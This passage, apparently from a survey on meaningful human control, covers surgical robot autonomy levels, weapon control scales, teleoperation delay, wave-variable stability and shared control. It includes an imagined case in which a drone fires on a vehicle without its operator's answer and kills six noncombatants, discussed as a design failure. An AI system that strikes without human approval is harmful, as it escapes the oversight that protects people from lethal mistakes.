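| 2. Task autonomy | Carries out a task that the surgeon has chosen | Watch without touching the controls, and interrupt if necessary | ROBODOC, STAR |
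| 3. Conditional autonomy | Generates a plan | Understand the plan, then approve it or choose another | CyberKnife |
| 4. High autonomy | Performs a whole operation under supervision | Not worked out | None in 2019 |
| 5. Full autonomy | Performs a whole operation unsupervised | Nothing | None in 2019 |

At Level 0, direct teleoperation, meaningful human control is built in. The robot alters the surgeon's movements only to bring them closer to what the surgeon intended, and the surgeon sees the result continuously and can correct it. This argument assumes clear video from inside the body with little delay, which a surgeon at a console in the same room can normally count on but a surgeon in another city may not.

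At Level 1, shared control, the robot can act against what the surgeon means to do. A virtual fixture, a guide or barrier created by software, may keep the instrument away from tissue that the surgeon has good reason to reach. The surgeon therefore needs a way to override the barrier, and enough time and information to judge when to do so. Ficuciello and colleagues add that surgeons have to check a barrier more often if the robot worked it out by machine learning than if they drew it themselves, because a learned barrier may be wrong in a way they don't expect.

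Level 2 is supervisory control of a single task, and two robots show how much supervision can vary within it. ROBODOC mills a cavity in the thigh bone for an artificial hip, following a plan the surgical team made from a scan. One study compared hip replacements done with hand tools and with the robot, 78 in total, all planned in the same way. In the robot group, no thigh bones fractured during surgery, and X-rays showed a better fit.

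The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), a research system, has stitched together two ends of intestine in an anaesthetised pig. Researchers placed fluorescent markers in the tissue, which the robot tracked with a special camera to plan its stitches and update the plan as the tissue moved. It used a force sensor to limit the tension on the thread. A surgeon could adjust the positions of the stitches. STAR's finished joins were better on several measures than those of expert surgeons who worked by hand through small incisions or with a teleoperated robot.

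In both cases the surgeon watches and can stop the robot, so both systems are at level 2. But bone stays where the scan showed it, while intestine shifts with breathing and blood flow, so STAR's supervisor has to look more often and judge both the tissue's movement and the robot's response to it. STAR's good results measure the quality of its stitches, and provide little evidence about whether a supervisor would have caught a bad one in time.

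At level 3, the surgeon's main duty is to review and approve the robot's plan before it acts. CyberKnife, for example, generates a plan for treating tumours with focused radiation. Ficuciello and colleagues argue that a surgeon's approval counts as control only if the surgeon understands why the robot proposes a plan, can compare it with the alternatives and has time to decide. They suggest that robots may need to explain their plans. In 2019, robots learned surgical strategies from human examples, so a surgeon had some chance of recognising those strategies. Ficuciello and colleagues expected plans to become harder to explain if later robots learned from other robots' plans and the results for patients.

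STAR plans its stitches as well as making them, so Ficuciello and colleagues also use it as an example of level 3. A surgeon working with it must therefore judge the plan and then watch the robot carry it out.

These duties also affect who is held responsible for an injury. A surgeon who neglected them may be responsible if closer attention would have prevented the harm. A surgeon who carried them out can cite that in their defence, and investigators should then look at others, such as the manufacturer. Ficuciello and colleagues propose that patients may need to be told when the surgeon can overrule the robot before they consent to an operation.

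### Expert supervisors and emergencies

Requiring real supervision can defeat one of the reasons for building a robot. In microsurgery, surgeons join blood vessels and nerves at the limit of what a human hand can do. Few people have the skill, and demand is growing as populations age and diabetes spreads. A robot that joined vessels by itself could let less expert surgeons offer these operations. But if only a leading microsurgeon can tell that a tiny vessel is slipping out of place, a less expert surgeon can't supervise the robot properly.

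Ficuciello and colleagues ask whether training could solve this, and leave the question open. The answer depends largely on whether people who can't make a good join can still recognise a bad one. Passengers who don't drive can often tell when a taxi is drifting out of its lane, but it is far from obvious that a surgeon who can't join a blood vessel a millimetre wide could spot a bad join in one. Researchers could test this by showing recordings of good and faulty joins to surgeons with different levels of experience. Even if the surgeons could recognise a fault, somebody would still have to finish the operation once the robot had stopped.

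Emergencies present a different conflict, because waiting for the surgeon's approval could delay treatment. When an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel) bursts, a robot might one day stabilise the patient faster than a surgeon could. Ficuciello and colleagues consider letting the robot start by default while the surgeon has a brief chance to veto. They also consider removing the veto, which would give the robot complete freedom over one narrow task, such as stopping the bleeding. They call this speculative arrangement "restricted unconditional autonomy" and place it between levels 3 and 4. No robot had it in 2019. In *Meaningful human control of increasingly autonomous robots for surgery*, Ficuciello, Hamedani and Tamburrini (2024) again found that the patient's benefit can conflict with the surgeon's control in emergency surgery and microsurgery.

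Ficuciello and colleagues describe this exception as giving up meaningful human control for the sake of the patient, but the robot might still meet the tracking and tracing conditions. A hospital could authorise it for one kind of bleeding, after tests, with a named surgeon who understands its limits and accepts responsibility for switching it on. The robot would then act in line with the surgeon's reasons, and the outcome would be traceable to the surgeon, even though nobody could interrupt the robot for those few minutes. Whether this counts as control depends on whether a person can exercise control entirely before the action or must keep it throughout. People disagree about the same question in the debate about weapons.

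### What surgical robots do alone in 2026

In hospitals, robots still do very little surgery alone. Nordqvist (2026), in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*, reports that a robot has completed a complex procedure on experimental tissue, but that surgeons still control operations on patients. In patients, robots work independently only on narrow, supervised tasks like those ROBODOC and CyberKnife were already doing in 2019. Some of the latest improvements help the surgeon at level 0. For example, in September 2026 the maker of da Vinci announced European clearance for force feedback, which lets surgeons feel some of what the instruments touch.

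News coverage can make robots seem more independent than they are. In July 2026, humanoid robots took part in two operations on pigs, a first according to ABC News' *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* (2026). Curl (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Perform World-First Surgeries Without Doctors Present in Medical Breakthrough*, explained that skilled surgeons controlled the robots' movements from a distance, so this was level 0 despite the headline. A humanoid robot alone at an operating table can be under closer human control than a robotic arm with a surgeon beside it.

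### Approving a plan, approving a target

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, drew up a comparable five-level scale for weapons. In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018), he finds only the first two levels acceptable, and the second only conditionally. Other scholars of law and ethics have used almost the same levels to argue that the right one depends on the weapon and its use.

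| Level | Who selects the target and starts the attack | Sharkey's verdict | If the rule varies with the weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about the target, then attacks | Ideal | Normal rule |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a person chooses | Acceptable if the person really deliberates | Normal rule |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve | Unacceptable | Allowed by exception, for example at sea with no civilians near |
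| 4 | A program selects a target and a person has limited time to veto | Unacceptable | Allowed by exception, for defence against objects such as missiles |
| 5 | A program selects and attacks | Unacceptable | Ruled out, unless limits of place and time are extremely tight |

Sharkey bases these verdicts on psychology. People have a fast, automatic way of thinking, which tends to make them accept whatever they are presented with, and a slower, deliberate one that needs time and attention. Someone thinking fast sees a man firing a rifle as an enemy, when a longer look might show that he is shooting at a wolf threatening his goats. If a computer has already marked the man as a target, an operator in a hurry will probably agree.

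For level 3, Sharkey cites an experiment by Mary Cummings on software for directing Tomahawk missiles in flight. Operators who had to approve the computer's recommendation were significantly less accurate when the recommendation was wrong. For level 4, he points to the Iraq war, in which American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. This evidence shows that approval and veto can fail badly, but not that they must fail even with more time, better information or a different display. Sharkey's total rejection of level 3 goes further than one experiment can support.

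Level 2 can also give the operator less control than its place on the scale suggests. If the program ranks its targets, an operator under pressure may just take the top one, which differs little from approving a single recommendation. Sharkey recognizes this problem and accepts level 2 only where people have the time and attention to consider whether each target is legitimate.

Ficuciello and colleagues consider approving a surgical robot's plan a demanding but legitimate duty, while Sharkey considers approving a target chosen by a computer unacceptable. The arrangement of person and machine is much the same in both cases, but the circumstances differ. A surgeon reviewing a radiation plan can usually take time, knows the patient and can send the plan back. A weapon's operator may have only seconds to decide, an incomplete picture and an opponent trying to deceive the sensors.

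Sharkey's necessary conditions also concern the situation more than the level. Commanders or operators need full awareness of the target area, the ability to notice and react to changes, active mental involvement in the attack, enough time to deliberate and a means of stopping the attack quickly. A level 3 system could meet all of these in principle, but Sharkey in effect predicts that it won't in practice.

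Those who want different rules for different weapons say that a person must be able to prevent harm when the weapon malfunctions, must be someone a court can hold responsible, and must make the decision about human life. How much control this requires depends on what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works. ROBODOC and STAR differed on the same points. A system that only shoots down incoming rockets could run with a human veto. Israel's Harpy NG, which can fly over an area for up to nine hours looking for radar transmitters, would need much closer control, because an enemy may move a transmitter next to a school in that time.

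Under this scheme, levels 1 and 2 apply to every weapon unless states have agreed on an exception. The scheme fits existing practice better than Sharkey's verdicts, which would rule out rocket defences that few people object to. Its weakness is that the exceptions for level 3 do not improve the operator's judgement. A person who approves targets at sea is as likely to accept a bad recommendation as one who does so in a city, although there are fewer civilians at sea who could be killed by the mistake.

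### Control by designers, planners and commanders

Most of these scales focus on the operator, who may have the least influence over what happens. Lena Trabucco, a specialist in AI and international law, makes this point in an article for the Modern War Institute that opens with an imagined drone strike. The drone detects enemy forces in a vehicle in a remote place, predicts that they will reach a residential area in fifteen seconds and requests permission to fire. The operator is still thinking when three seconds remain. With one second left, the drone fires without an answer and kills six noncombatants.

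Trabucco argues that asking only whether the operator had control leaves out most of the relevant decisions. Developers set the limits of the drone's behaviour. A campaign planner decided to use it in this area and authorised strikes in remote places. Even the operator's choice depends on earlier decisions about the display. An operator may decide differently if the screen shows a 95 per cent chance of an enemy rather than a 5 per cent chance of a mistake.

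In the imagined case, somebody built or configured the drone to fire if the operator did not respond. Requiring the operator's approval instead would have protected the six people better than training an operator who had fifteen seconds to decide. The planner's control failed the tracking condition, as the operator's did. The planner meant to keep strikes away from civilians, but the drone fired as the vehicle was about to reach them.

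Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people far from the action can exercise control. Their tracking condition doesn't specify whose reasons count, so a system can satisfy it by responding to the reasons of its designers or of legislators. For example, an automated car should obey traffic law even when its passenger wants to go faster. They also partly accept the legal scholar Mark Roorda's argument that commanders who follow NATO's targeting procedures can control an autonomous weapon with no operator involved at the moment of attack. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who campaigns against such weapons, insists that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens.

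Their reservation about Roorda is that commanders may not know enough to deploy such a weapon responsibly. A commander would have to know how it performs on that particular battlefield, whether someone could hack it, whether anyone could switch it off at once and how well its supervisors are trained. A procedure can require this knowledge without ensuring that commanders have it. If they don't, the attack still traces back to a person in command, but that person lacks the necessary understanding.

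Control in advance works best when the person's decision leaves the machine little to choose. If a crew fires several missiles at a particular column of tanks, the missiles may divide the tanks among themselves, but a person has already picked the targets. A missile that searches a marked area for anything resembling a tank leaves more to the machine. Britain's Brimstone missile originally worked this way. In 2007, for the campaign in Afghanistan, the Royal Air Force asked for a version that let a person select the target with a laser.

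Likewise, in the waste cell, the engineer who limits the arm's grip force has more control over whether it crushes a canister than the operator does, since the operator can't judge force through a camera. But the engineer won't be there when a canister slips, so someone in the building still needs to know about the limit and what it doesn't cover.

Spreading control over more people therefore makes tracing more likely to fail, because each group can more easily assume that another has dealt with a problem. Trabucco treats accountability as separate from control because it arises after the event and doesn't change how the weapon behaves. But tracing gives a reason to keep the two together, since planners who expect to answer for a strike have a motive to find out beforehand what the drone does when nobody replies.

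### Is tracking too loose?

An engineer might object that tracking isn't control, because in engineering a controller causes a machine's behavior. A robot that happened to do exactly what its owner would want could seem to satisfy the tracking condition even if the owner had no way to influence it.

Supporters of the theory deliberately depart from the engineering view. According to *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, control should depend mainly on how far a system's behaviour matches people's reasons and changes with them, and less on the causal connection. One argument for this is that a causal connection can provide very little meaningful control, as the fire button example shows. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* adds that operators may also have too little time, and that their display may steer them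 towards one answer.

The reply succeeds if tracking requires a robot to respond to changes in people's reasons as well as changes in the facts. A robot that nobody can influence may suit its owner now, but it fails this requirement because it won't respond when the owner's priorities change. Designers can test for this by changing an instruction or a limit and seeing whether the robot's behaviour changes accordingly. The engineer's objection still stands if they test only whether the robot behaves well under its present instructions.

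Another difficulty is deciding which reasons the robot should track. Veluwenkamp (2022) distinguishes motivating reasons, which are the beliefs and desires that lead someone to act, from normative reasons, which are facts that count for or against the action. The two can diverge in the waste cell. An operator who wants to finish the job might order the arm to lower a canister into a space that looks empty but already holds another one. An arm that tracks motivating reasons would lower the canister because the operator believes the space is free, while one that tracks normative reasons would stop because the space is full.

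Veluwenkamp argues that tracking should mean responding to good reasons, because theories of personal responsibility also depend on people's capacity to recognise good reasons. This makes the condition much stricter. It would also seem to mean that the commander's unlawful attack no longer counts as being under meaningful human control, since a weapon that helps to commit a crime is not responding to good reasons. That is an awkward result if the point of the theory is to find someone responsible, because the commander did control the weapon.

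Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, shows that the strict reading can also go too far. It seems right for an automated car to refuse a passenger who wants to drive over a neighbour's flower bed out of revenge. It is less clear that the car should refuse to take a gambling addict to a casino to bet a child's college savings. A morally bounded domain could settle this by leaving the choice of destination to the passenger.

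Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio sort reasons another way, ranking them from immediate ones, such as wanting to steer now, to distant ones, such as getting home safely. The system follows the most immediate reason that doesn't conflict with a more distant one. In their example, a driver called Lucy asks for the wheel and gets it, but the car takes it back when she fails to slow down for an obstruction. This is traded control with a rule for when the machine may interrupt.

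Kozlovski then raises a problem that neither solution removes. Sometimes the relevant reasons together don't favour one option, yet the options aren't equally good either. Someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist may face this problem. So could a surgical robot, if one plan carries a slightly higher risk of bleeding and the other a slightly higher risk of a lasting scar. Software that picks one is not tracking anybody's reasons, because the reasons don't favour either. Kozlovski argues that the problem extends to tracing, which often depends on whether a person can understand why the system chose as it did.

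Kozlovski leaves the solution to later work. For a robot with time to spare, the obvious design is to have it recognise such cases and ask a person to choose. Approval at level 3 is then valuable even if the surgeon is no better at planning than the robot, because the surgeon can ask the patient which risk matters more.

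## What can weaken a teleoperator's control?

Even in direct teleoperation, the operator decides on each movement using images, and sometimes force feedback, relayed through several pieces of equipment. The command then passes through more equipment before the robot moves. Each piece can lose or delay information, so an operator may have full authority over every movement and still be unable to get the result they want.

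### From the camera to the motor

Draper's *Human factors in telemanipulation* draws on about fifteen years of work with remote arms at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. According to Draper, operators have trouble when information arrives late, when the picture doesn't line up with their hand movements, or when equipment filters out some of the information. Practice reduces these effects but doesn't remove them.

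| Link | What it can lose | Example in the waste cell |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Field of view | The gripper hides the rim of the cask |
| Network to the operator | Time, and parts of the picture | The canister has swung further since the picture left |
| Display | Detail and depth | The operator can't tell whether the canister is in front of the pipe or touching it |
| Eye | Attention | The operator watches the gap and misses a force reading |
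| Hand controller | Touch and ease of movement | A heavy handle slows small corrections |
| Network to the robot | Time, and some commands | The arm moves on after the hand has stopped |
| Motor | Speed | The arm lags behind a quick correction |

A single camera shows both eyes the same image, which removes one of the cues people use to judge distance. Shadows, perspective and overlapping objects still help them judge it. Draper concluded from earlier experiments that stereoscopic pictures are most useful in cluttered or changing scenes and matter less to practised operators. Draper also concluded from them that a sharper picture may help at least as much as a stereoscopic one.

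Designers sometimes fit cameras wherever there is room, and the arm then blocks the view. Operators can cope with a camera up to about 60 degrees to one side or above the horizontal, but often need several partial views. They also have to aim the cameras while they work. A camera that follows the gripper automatically saves effort, but if it follows continuously, the operator may lose the sense that the arm is moving. Draper's remedy was to let the gripper move a short distance before the camera turns.

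Without touch, an operator can press too hard and not know it. Motors in the hand controller address this by producing force feedback. In one experiment that Draper reviewed, people with force feedback made fewer errors and pressed less hard on the parts, though they weren't significantly faster. Force feedback is most useful when dust or a bad angle spoils the view, but it can add weight and friction to the controller.

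In another experiment, people did a task by hand while looking directly at it, by hand while watching it on television, and through a remote arm while watching it on television. The arm impaired their performance far more than the television did. Hands normally make fine corrections at up to about 9 hertz, but people using one of the best remote arms of the time managed only about 3. Draper attributed this mainly to the controller's friction and inertia. These measurements are decades old and newer arms may do better, but improving the arm may still help operators more than improving the cameras.

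### What a delay costs

At 50 km/h, a vehicle travels about 4.2 metres in 300 milliseconds. If it takes that long in total for the picture to reach the operator and the command to return, a remote driver brakes 4.2 metres later than an equally alert driver in the car. People also take 250 to 300 milliseconds to react to something they see, according to *Teleoperation of Humanoid Robots* (Darvish, Penco and colleagues, 2023). The car therefore travels more than 7.6 metres between a pedestrian stepping out and the brakes receiving the command. This is a good reason for the remote staff of robotaxis to advise the car and let it steer itself.

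With longer delays, people change how they work. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, found that most operators spontaneously adopted the habit of moving and then waiting. They did so consistently enough for Ferrell to predict how long a task would take from trials without any delay. Leaving out reaction times, the relation is roughly:

time with delay ≈ time without delay + (number of waits × round-trip delay)

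A job that takes 10 seconds without a delay and needs eight waits would take about 38 seconds with a delay of 3.5 seconds.

Ferrell used a simple device that could move in two directions and grasp. Black's *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay* (1970) repeated the work with an arm that could move and turn in every direction. Black delayed the picture by 3.5 seconds by running a videotape from one recorder to another. For comparison, a signal sent to the moon and back through relay satellites would take five or six seconds. Three students stacked blocks, moved a peg between holes and fitted a plate over a peg in 360 trials, some with the delay and some without.

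All three students moved, then waited, although nobody had told them to. The delay did the most harm to final positioning, which needed many small moves with a wait after each. The students also found it hard to hold the controller still for 3.5 seconds, since even breathing could shift it. Black had turned off the force feedback, and they sometimes jammed the gripper against the table without realising why it wouldn't move.

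The habit of pausing between moves is hard to suppress. *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, a telesurgery-related study, tested how well people could follow a path with delays of up to 2.5 seconds. The experimenters had to impose a time limit and a set pace to stop them from pausing.

Moving and then waiting to see the result works if the scene does not change in the meantime. A canister on a rack will still be there 3.5 seconds later, so a patient operator can place it accurately, though delay slows the work. But if the canister starts to slip, the operator will see it slipping only after it has hit the floor, too late to control it.

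### How force feedback can make a delay worse

Force feedback restores some of the lost sense of touch, but through a delayed link it can make the arm uncontrollable. Slotine and Niemeyer, in *Telerobotic system*, a patent from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, explain how. In the waste cell, it would go like this:

1. The operator pushes the arm towards the wall of the cask. The arm touches the wall, but the operator feels nothing yet and keeps pushing.
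2. The arm follows these commands and presses harder and harder.
3. The large force finally reaches the hand controller and throws the operator's hand back.
4. The arm copies this backward jerk and pulls away from the wall, too late and too far. The operator pushes forward again, and the swings grow.

Darvish and colleagues report that a round-trip delay of about 100 milliseconds, which is typical of the internet, can cause instability. Sometimes the operator causes it by overcorrecting for errors that are already out of date. With force feedback, the control system can also cause it by itself. Ferrell's operators did not have the second problem because they had no force feedback.

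Engineers analyse it by tracking energy. A system is passive if it can store or absorb energy but can't give out more than it has received. Springs and brakes are passive. If every part of a system is passive and the parts are connected in the usual way, the whole is passive too, and its movements can't grow without an outside source of energy. Engineers generally assume that the operator and the surroundings behave passively, so they need to make sure the link does too.

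Mechanical power is force times velocity. Let F₁ and V₁ be the force and velocity at the operator's hand, and F₂ and V₂ those at the arm. The net power going into the link is then:

P = F₁V₁ − F₂V₂

An ordinary link sends velocity one way and force the other, each with a delay d:

V₂(t) = V₁(t − d) and F₁(t) = F₂(t − d)

Suppose the arm has just met a springy surface and pushes into it with 20 newtons at 0.1 metres a second, delivering 2 watts. The operator's hand is also moving at 0.1 metres a second, but the force hasn't reached it yet, so F₁ is zero and the operator puts in no power. P is therefore −2 watts. The arm's motors supply energy that the operator didn't put in, and this energy can add to the swings.

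Adding friction everywhere would absorb the surplus energy, but *Passive Stability and Adaptive Control of Teleoperated System using Wave Variables* (Mudhangulla, Rajarajan and Anubi, 2024) points out that the operator would then have to keep pushing just to keep the arm moving.

### Wave variables, step by step

Slotine and Niemeyer's solution was to stop sending force and velocity separately. Each end combines them into two new quantities, called wave variables. One, u, travels from the operator to the robot, and the other, w, travels back:

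u = (F + bV) / √(2b)

w = (F − bV) / √(2b)

The designer chooses the positive number b, known as the wave impedance. Squaring and subtracting gives:

½u² − ½w² = FV

The power at each end is therefore the power carried by one wave minus the power carried by the other. The link delays both waves but doesn't otherwise change them:

u₂(t) = u₁(t − d) and w₁(t) = w₂(t − d)

Starting from rest, adding up the power that has gone into the link and subtracting what has come out leaves only the waves still on their way:

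E(t) = ½ ∫ (u₁² + w₂²) dτ, taken from t − d to t

This is a sum of squares, so it can't be negative. With any constant delay, therefore, the link never gives out more energy than it has received.

The robot's side of the calculation shows what this does in practice. The robot receives u₂, measures the contact force F₂ and works out how fast to move:

V₂ = (√(2b) × u₂ − F₂) / b

When the arm touches the wall, F₂ rises and the commanded velocity drops immediately, before the operator knows about the contact. In the ordinary link, the arm would have kept following an old velocity command. The robot has thus taken over some of the reaction to contact from the operator, even though the operator is still steering.

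### The price in feel

Hirche, Bauer and Buss, in *Transparency of Haptic Telepresence Systems with Constant Time Delay*, worked out what this stability costs. For slow movements and a round-trip delay T, an arm moving through empty space feels as if it had an extra mass of:

m = bT / 2

A surface of stiffness k feels softer than it is:

felt stiffness = 2bk / (2b + Tk)

Even a perfectly rigid wall can't feel stiffer than 2b/T. Hirche and colleagues checked the formulas with a motorised paddle and a simulated wall, at delays from 5 to 400 milliseconds, and the measurements agreed well. With their settings (b = 125 newton-seconds per metre and a wall of 12,500 newtons per metre), the formulas give:

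| Round-trip delay | Extra mass in free movement | Felt stiffness of the wall | Highest stiffness possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 0.6 kg | 8,300 N/m | 25,000 N/m |
| 100 ms | 6.3 kg | 2,100 N/m | 2,500 N/m |
| 400 ms | 25 kg | 600 N/m | 625 N/m |

A larger b makes walls feel harder but also makes the arm feel heavier. People perceive a wall as rigid when its stiffness is at least about 24,200 newtons per metre. With a delay of 100 milliseconds, b would have to be 1,210 to reach that stiffness, and moving the arm through empty air would feel like pushing 60 kilograms. Slotine and Niemeyer suggested letting operators adjust b to choose between fast movement with poor force feedback and slow movement with good force feedback. Biggers, Jacobsen and Davis found a similar trade-off in another type of force-reflecting control, in which each side moves to match the other's position.

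A surgeon may care less about how hard tissue feels than about whether one piece feels harder than another. With b at 125 and a delay of 100 milliseconds, doubling the wall's stiffness to 25,000 newtons per metre raises the felt stiffness by only 9 per cent. In some experiments, the smallest difference people noticed with hand and arm was about 23 per cent, so the operator would probably miss the change even though the link would be stable.

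Stability also doesn't guarantee that the arm settles quickly. Mudhangulla and colleagues connected a driving cockpit to a model racing car and found that long delays still caused oscillation even when they used wave variables. They added software at the operator's end to predict the car's response and at the car's end to predict the driver's next movement. Predicting a remote machine's response depends on a good model of the machine, which is easier to build for a car on a smooth floor than for an arm touching something unfamiliar.

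Delay varies on real networks, which makes the problem harder. A system can hold early messages back so that all of them arrive equally late, but this adds to the delay. *Beyond Wave Variables* (Mitiche, Ferguene and Oussalah, 2025) replaced the wave calculation with a combination of learned models trained to cope with varying delay and noise. Operators' sense of the remote side was about as accurate as with wave variables, but only in simulation, so the result is weak evidence of how the method would behave with a real arm and an unexpected contact.

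### Moving moon rocks by joystick or by gaze

Another remedy is to take the person out of the fast control loop. *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with joystick control in virtual reality. Sixteen people aged 21 to 29 used a simulated arm on a lunar rover to pick up rocks and put them on a platform.

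Operators used the joystick to steer the arm and work the gripper throughout. In the supervisory mode, they looked at a rock, the software highlighted it and they pressed a button to confirm. The arm then picked up the rock by itself. They chose where to put it in the same way. The button was there because people look at many things they don't want a robot to grab.

Everyone used both modes with a large target area (30 centimetres square) and a small one (10 centimetres square), and at three levels of extra work: none, acknowledging routine audio checks, or telling apart two emergency alerts. That made twelve conditions, with three rocks in each.

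| Measure | Joystick | Gaze and button |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per rock | 47.65 s | 18.43 s |
| Time spent grasping | 27.8 s | 6.6 s |
| Workload rating, 0 to 100 | 32.54 | 18.26 |
| Average error, large target | 7.50 cm | 6.29 cm |
| Average error, small target | 2.43 cm | 4.12 cm |
| Rocks placed successfully, small target | 135 of 144 | 126 of 144 |

Supervisory control was much faster and less tiring than joystick control, and alerts slowed people down less on average. People answered the alerts about equally well in both modes. With the joystick, they spent 32 per cent of the time watching the gripper, compared with 8 per cent in the supervisory mode, where they looked more at the platform.

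For the small target, however, the joystick was more accurate. A person steering the arm could see that a rock was slightly off and correct its position before letting go. In the supervisory mode, the arm went to the point the person had looked at and released the rock 5 centimetres above the surface. The eye tracker could be off by up to one degree, or 1.7 centimetres at a distance of one metre. Part of the error may therefore come from choosing the target by gaze, and a designer might reduce it by letting people nudge an outline of the rock into place before the arm moves.

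The speed advantage may be smaller outside the simulator, which gave the arm each rock's exact position. A real rover would have to estimate this from camera images, in harsh light and dust. Most participants also had little joystick experience, and trained operators might do better. The experiment didn't include transmission delay, which would probably hurt joystick control more, because joystick accuracy depended on continuous correction.

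### Humanoids with a remote operator

Humanoid robots add two problems: the operator often wears a headset, and the robot can fall over. A person's eyes compensate for head movements, but a walking robot's cameras don't, so operators often get motion sickness. A delayed picture makes it worse.

To stay upright, a robot has to correct its balance before it has tipped too far. Darvish and colleagues give the longest delay it can tolerate as:

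critical delay = β × √(h / g)

Here h is the height of the robot's centre of mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and β depends on the operator, the control method and the motors. Halving the height cuts the permitted delay by about 30 per cent. For the same reason, a pencil is harder than a broom to balance on a fingertip. Some designs let the robot override any command that would tip it over. Others push on the operator's body to signal that the robot is losing balance, and leave the correction to the operator. The second approach allows movements that the robot's software would have blocked, but it needs a fast link and a skilled operator.

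After the Fukushima nuclear accident, the American defence research agency DARPA held a competition for robots that could work in disasters. It gave the teams a continuous connection of only 9,600 bits per second and a fast one that kept dropping out. Most teams sent general commands and used no force feedback, but waiting for results still slowed them considerably.

Who the operator should be depends on the job. In the operations on pigs in July 2026, surgeons steered the humanoids, and they could judge the tissue as well as move the instruments. A company that sends a humanoid into a warehouse or a home may use staff who know the robot well but not the place, so they may not know that a shelf is loose or that a resident is unsteady. To meet the tracing condition, someone has to tell the operator such things before the work starts.

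In a home, the operator's view affects privacy as well as safety. A wide view helps the operator notice a child behind the robot, but it also lets the operator, a stranger, see the resident's bedroom and letters. Blurring faces or closing off rooms protects the resident's privacy but gives the operator less information. One solution is to have software on the robot detect people at full resolution and stop the robot for them, while the operator gets a reduced picture. The operator then relies on that software to protect anyone they can't see.

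The resident also can't tell from a humanoid's appearance whether a person is operating it. In one project that Darvish and colleagues describe, robots talked to passers-by in a shopping mall autonomously, but a human operator sometimes took over to handle an unexpected question. This may do little harm in a mall, but at home people undress, argue and discuss their health in front of a machine that they may believe no one is operating. Residents should know beforehand when an operator can connect, what the operator can see and record, and who is responsible for damage. They also need a visible sign that someone is connected and a way to stop the robot that doesn't depend on the network. Without these, the person most affected by the robot may have no control over it, even if the operator controls it closely.

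### When should the robot close the inner loop?

The inner loop is the fast cycle of sensing and correcting within each movement. Letting the robot run this loop gives the operator less control over movements but often more control over the outcome. The operator gains control over the outcome when something can go wrong faster than they can respond and the robot can sense the problem locally.

When a teleoperator wipes a contaminated surface, a small error in speed can make the tool lose contact or press too hard. In *Design and Evaluation of a Touchscreen-Based Teleoperation Interface for Robotic Manipulators*, García Cárdenas, Kenan and colleagues (2026) had people in Bristol steer a robot arm in Genoa by moving a finger over a live picture, while the robot regulated how hard it pressed. Twenty people took a median of 2.50 minutes with the touchscreen and 5.38 minutes with a joystick, and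 rated the touchscreen as less demanding. The study compared ways of giving commands, so it doesn't show how much the automatic pressure control contributed. But the case for that control is clear even with a delay of under 100 milliseconds, as in this study, because the robot can correct the pressure before the operator could feel the error.

In the waste cell, a gripper that tightens as soon as a canister slips does what the operator wants when the operator can't. By the tracking condition, this arm is under better human control than one that copies the operator's hand movements exactly but 3.5 seconds too late.

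The handover reduces control when the operator can see something important that the robot can't sense, or has an aim that the command doesn't express. If the operator notices a crack in the canister and wants to hold it gently, a gripper that tightens automatically will work against them. The operator then needs to know that the reflex exists and be able to turn it off or lower the force limit. The same applies to the last few centimetres of a precise placement, where the lunar study favoured the joystick. With a long delay, the operator could keep control of that final step by making small moves and waiting after each, provided the rock or canister stays put.

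## What happens when person and robot steer together?

When a robot runs part of the inner loop while the operator keeps hold of the controls, the system has to combine their inputs. Software can average their commands, or it can guide or block the robot's tool with a virtual fixture. Motors can also push on the wheel or handle the person is holding. All three methods work well while person and robot are steering toward the same target. When their inputs conflict, the methods differ in how hard the person has to work to override the robot and whether the person can tell there is a conflict.

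### Averaging two commands

In linear blending, the robot carries out a weighted average of the person's command and the one its own software would give:

executed command = (1 − α) × U + α × P

U is the person's command, P is the robot's, and α is the robot's share of control, from 0 (direct teleoperation) to 1 (the robot alone). *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2012) showed that many earlier kinds of assistance fit this formula, with different choices of P and α.

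To calculate P, the software has to predict what the person is reaching for. A crude method picks the nearest object. A better one uses the whole path so far and gives less weight to any object for which that path would be a long detour. In Dragan and Srinivasa's data, the path method predicted the right object for a significantly larger share of each movement.

The robot's share can rise with the software's confidence in its guess. Dragan and Srinivasa used a simple measure of confidence:

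c = max(0, 1 − d/D)

Here d is the distance to the predicted object, and D is the distance beyond which confidence is zero. They compared a timid setting, in which the robot's share of control grew with its confidence but never became total, with an aggressive one, in which the robot took over once its confidence passed a threshold. Eight students moved their own arms to make a robot grasp an object on a table. On hard tasks where the robot predicted the right object, all eight were faster with the aggressive setting. When it predicted the wrong object, the timid setting was faster on average.

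Dragan and Srinivasa estimated that aggressive assistance saves time overall only if the robot is wrong in less than 16 per cent of cases. The estimate is based only on lost time, so the acceptable error rate would be much lower in a waste cell, where a wrong grasp could damage a canister.

### Pushing back against a wrong guess

Suppose the operator in the waste cell wants the canister on the left of the rack, but the software has guessed the one on the right and commands 10 centimetres a second in that direction. Pushing the stick all the way commands 20 centimetres a second. Counting leftward movement as positive, the arm's speed is:

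speed = (1 − α) × U − α × 10

| Robot's share (α) | Command needed to keep the arm still | Command needed to move left at 10 cm/s | Result of pushing the stick fully left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 cm/s | 10 cm/s | 20 cm/s left |
| 0.2 | 2.5 cm/s | 15 cm/s | 14 cm/s left |
| 0.5 | 10 cm/s | 30 cm/s (impossible) | 5 cm/s left |
| 0.67 | 20 cm/s | 50 cm/s (impossible) | Arm stays still |
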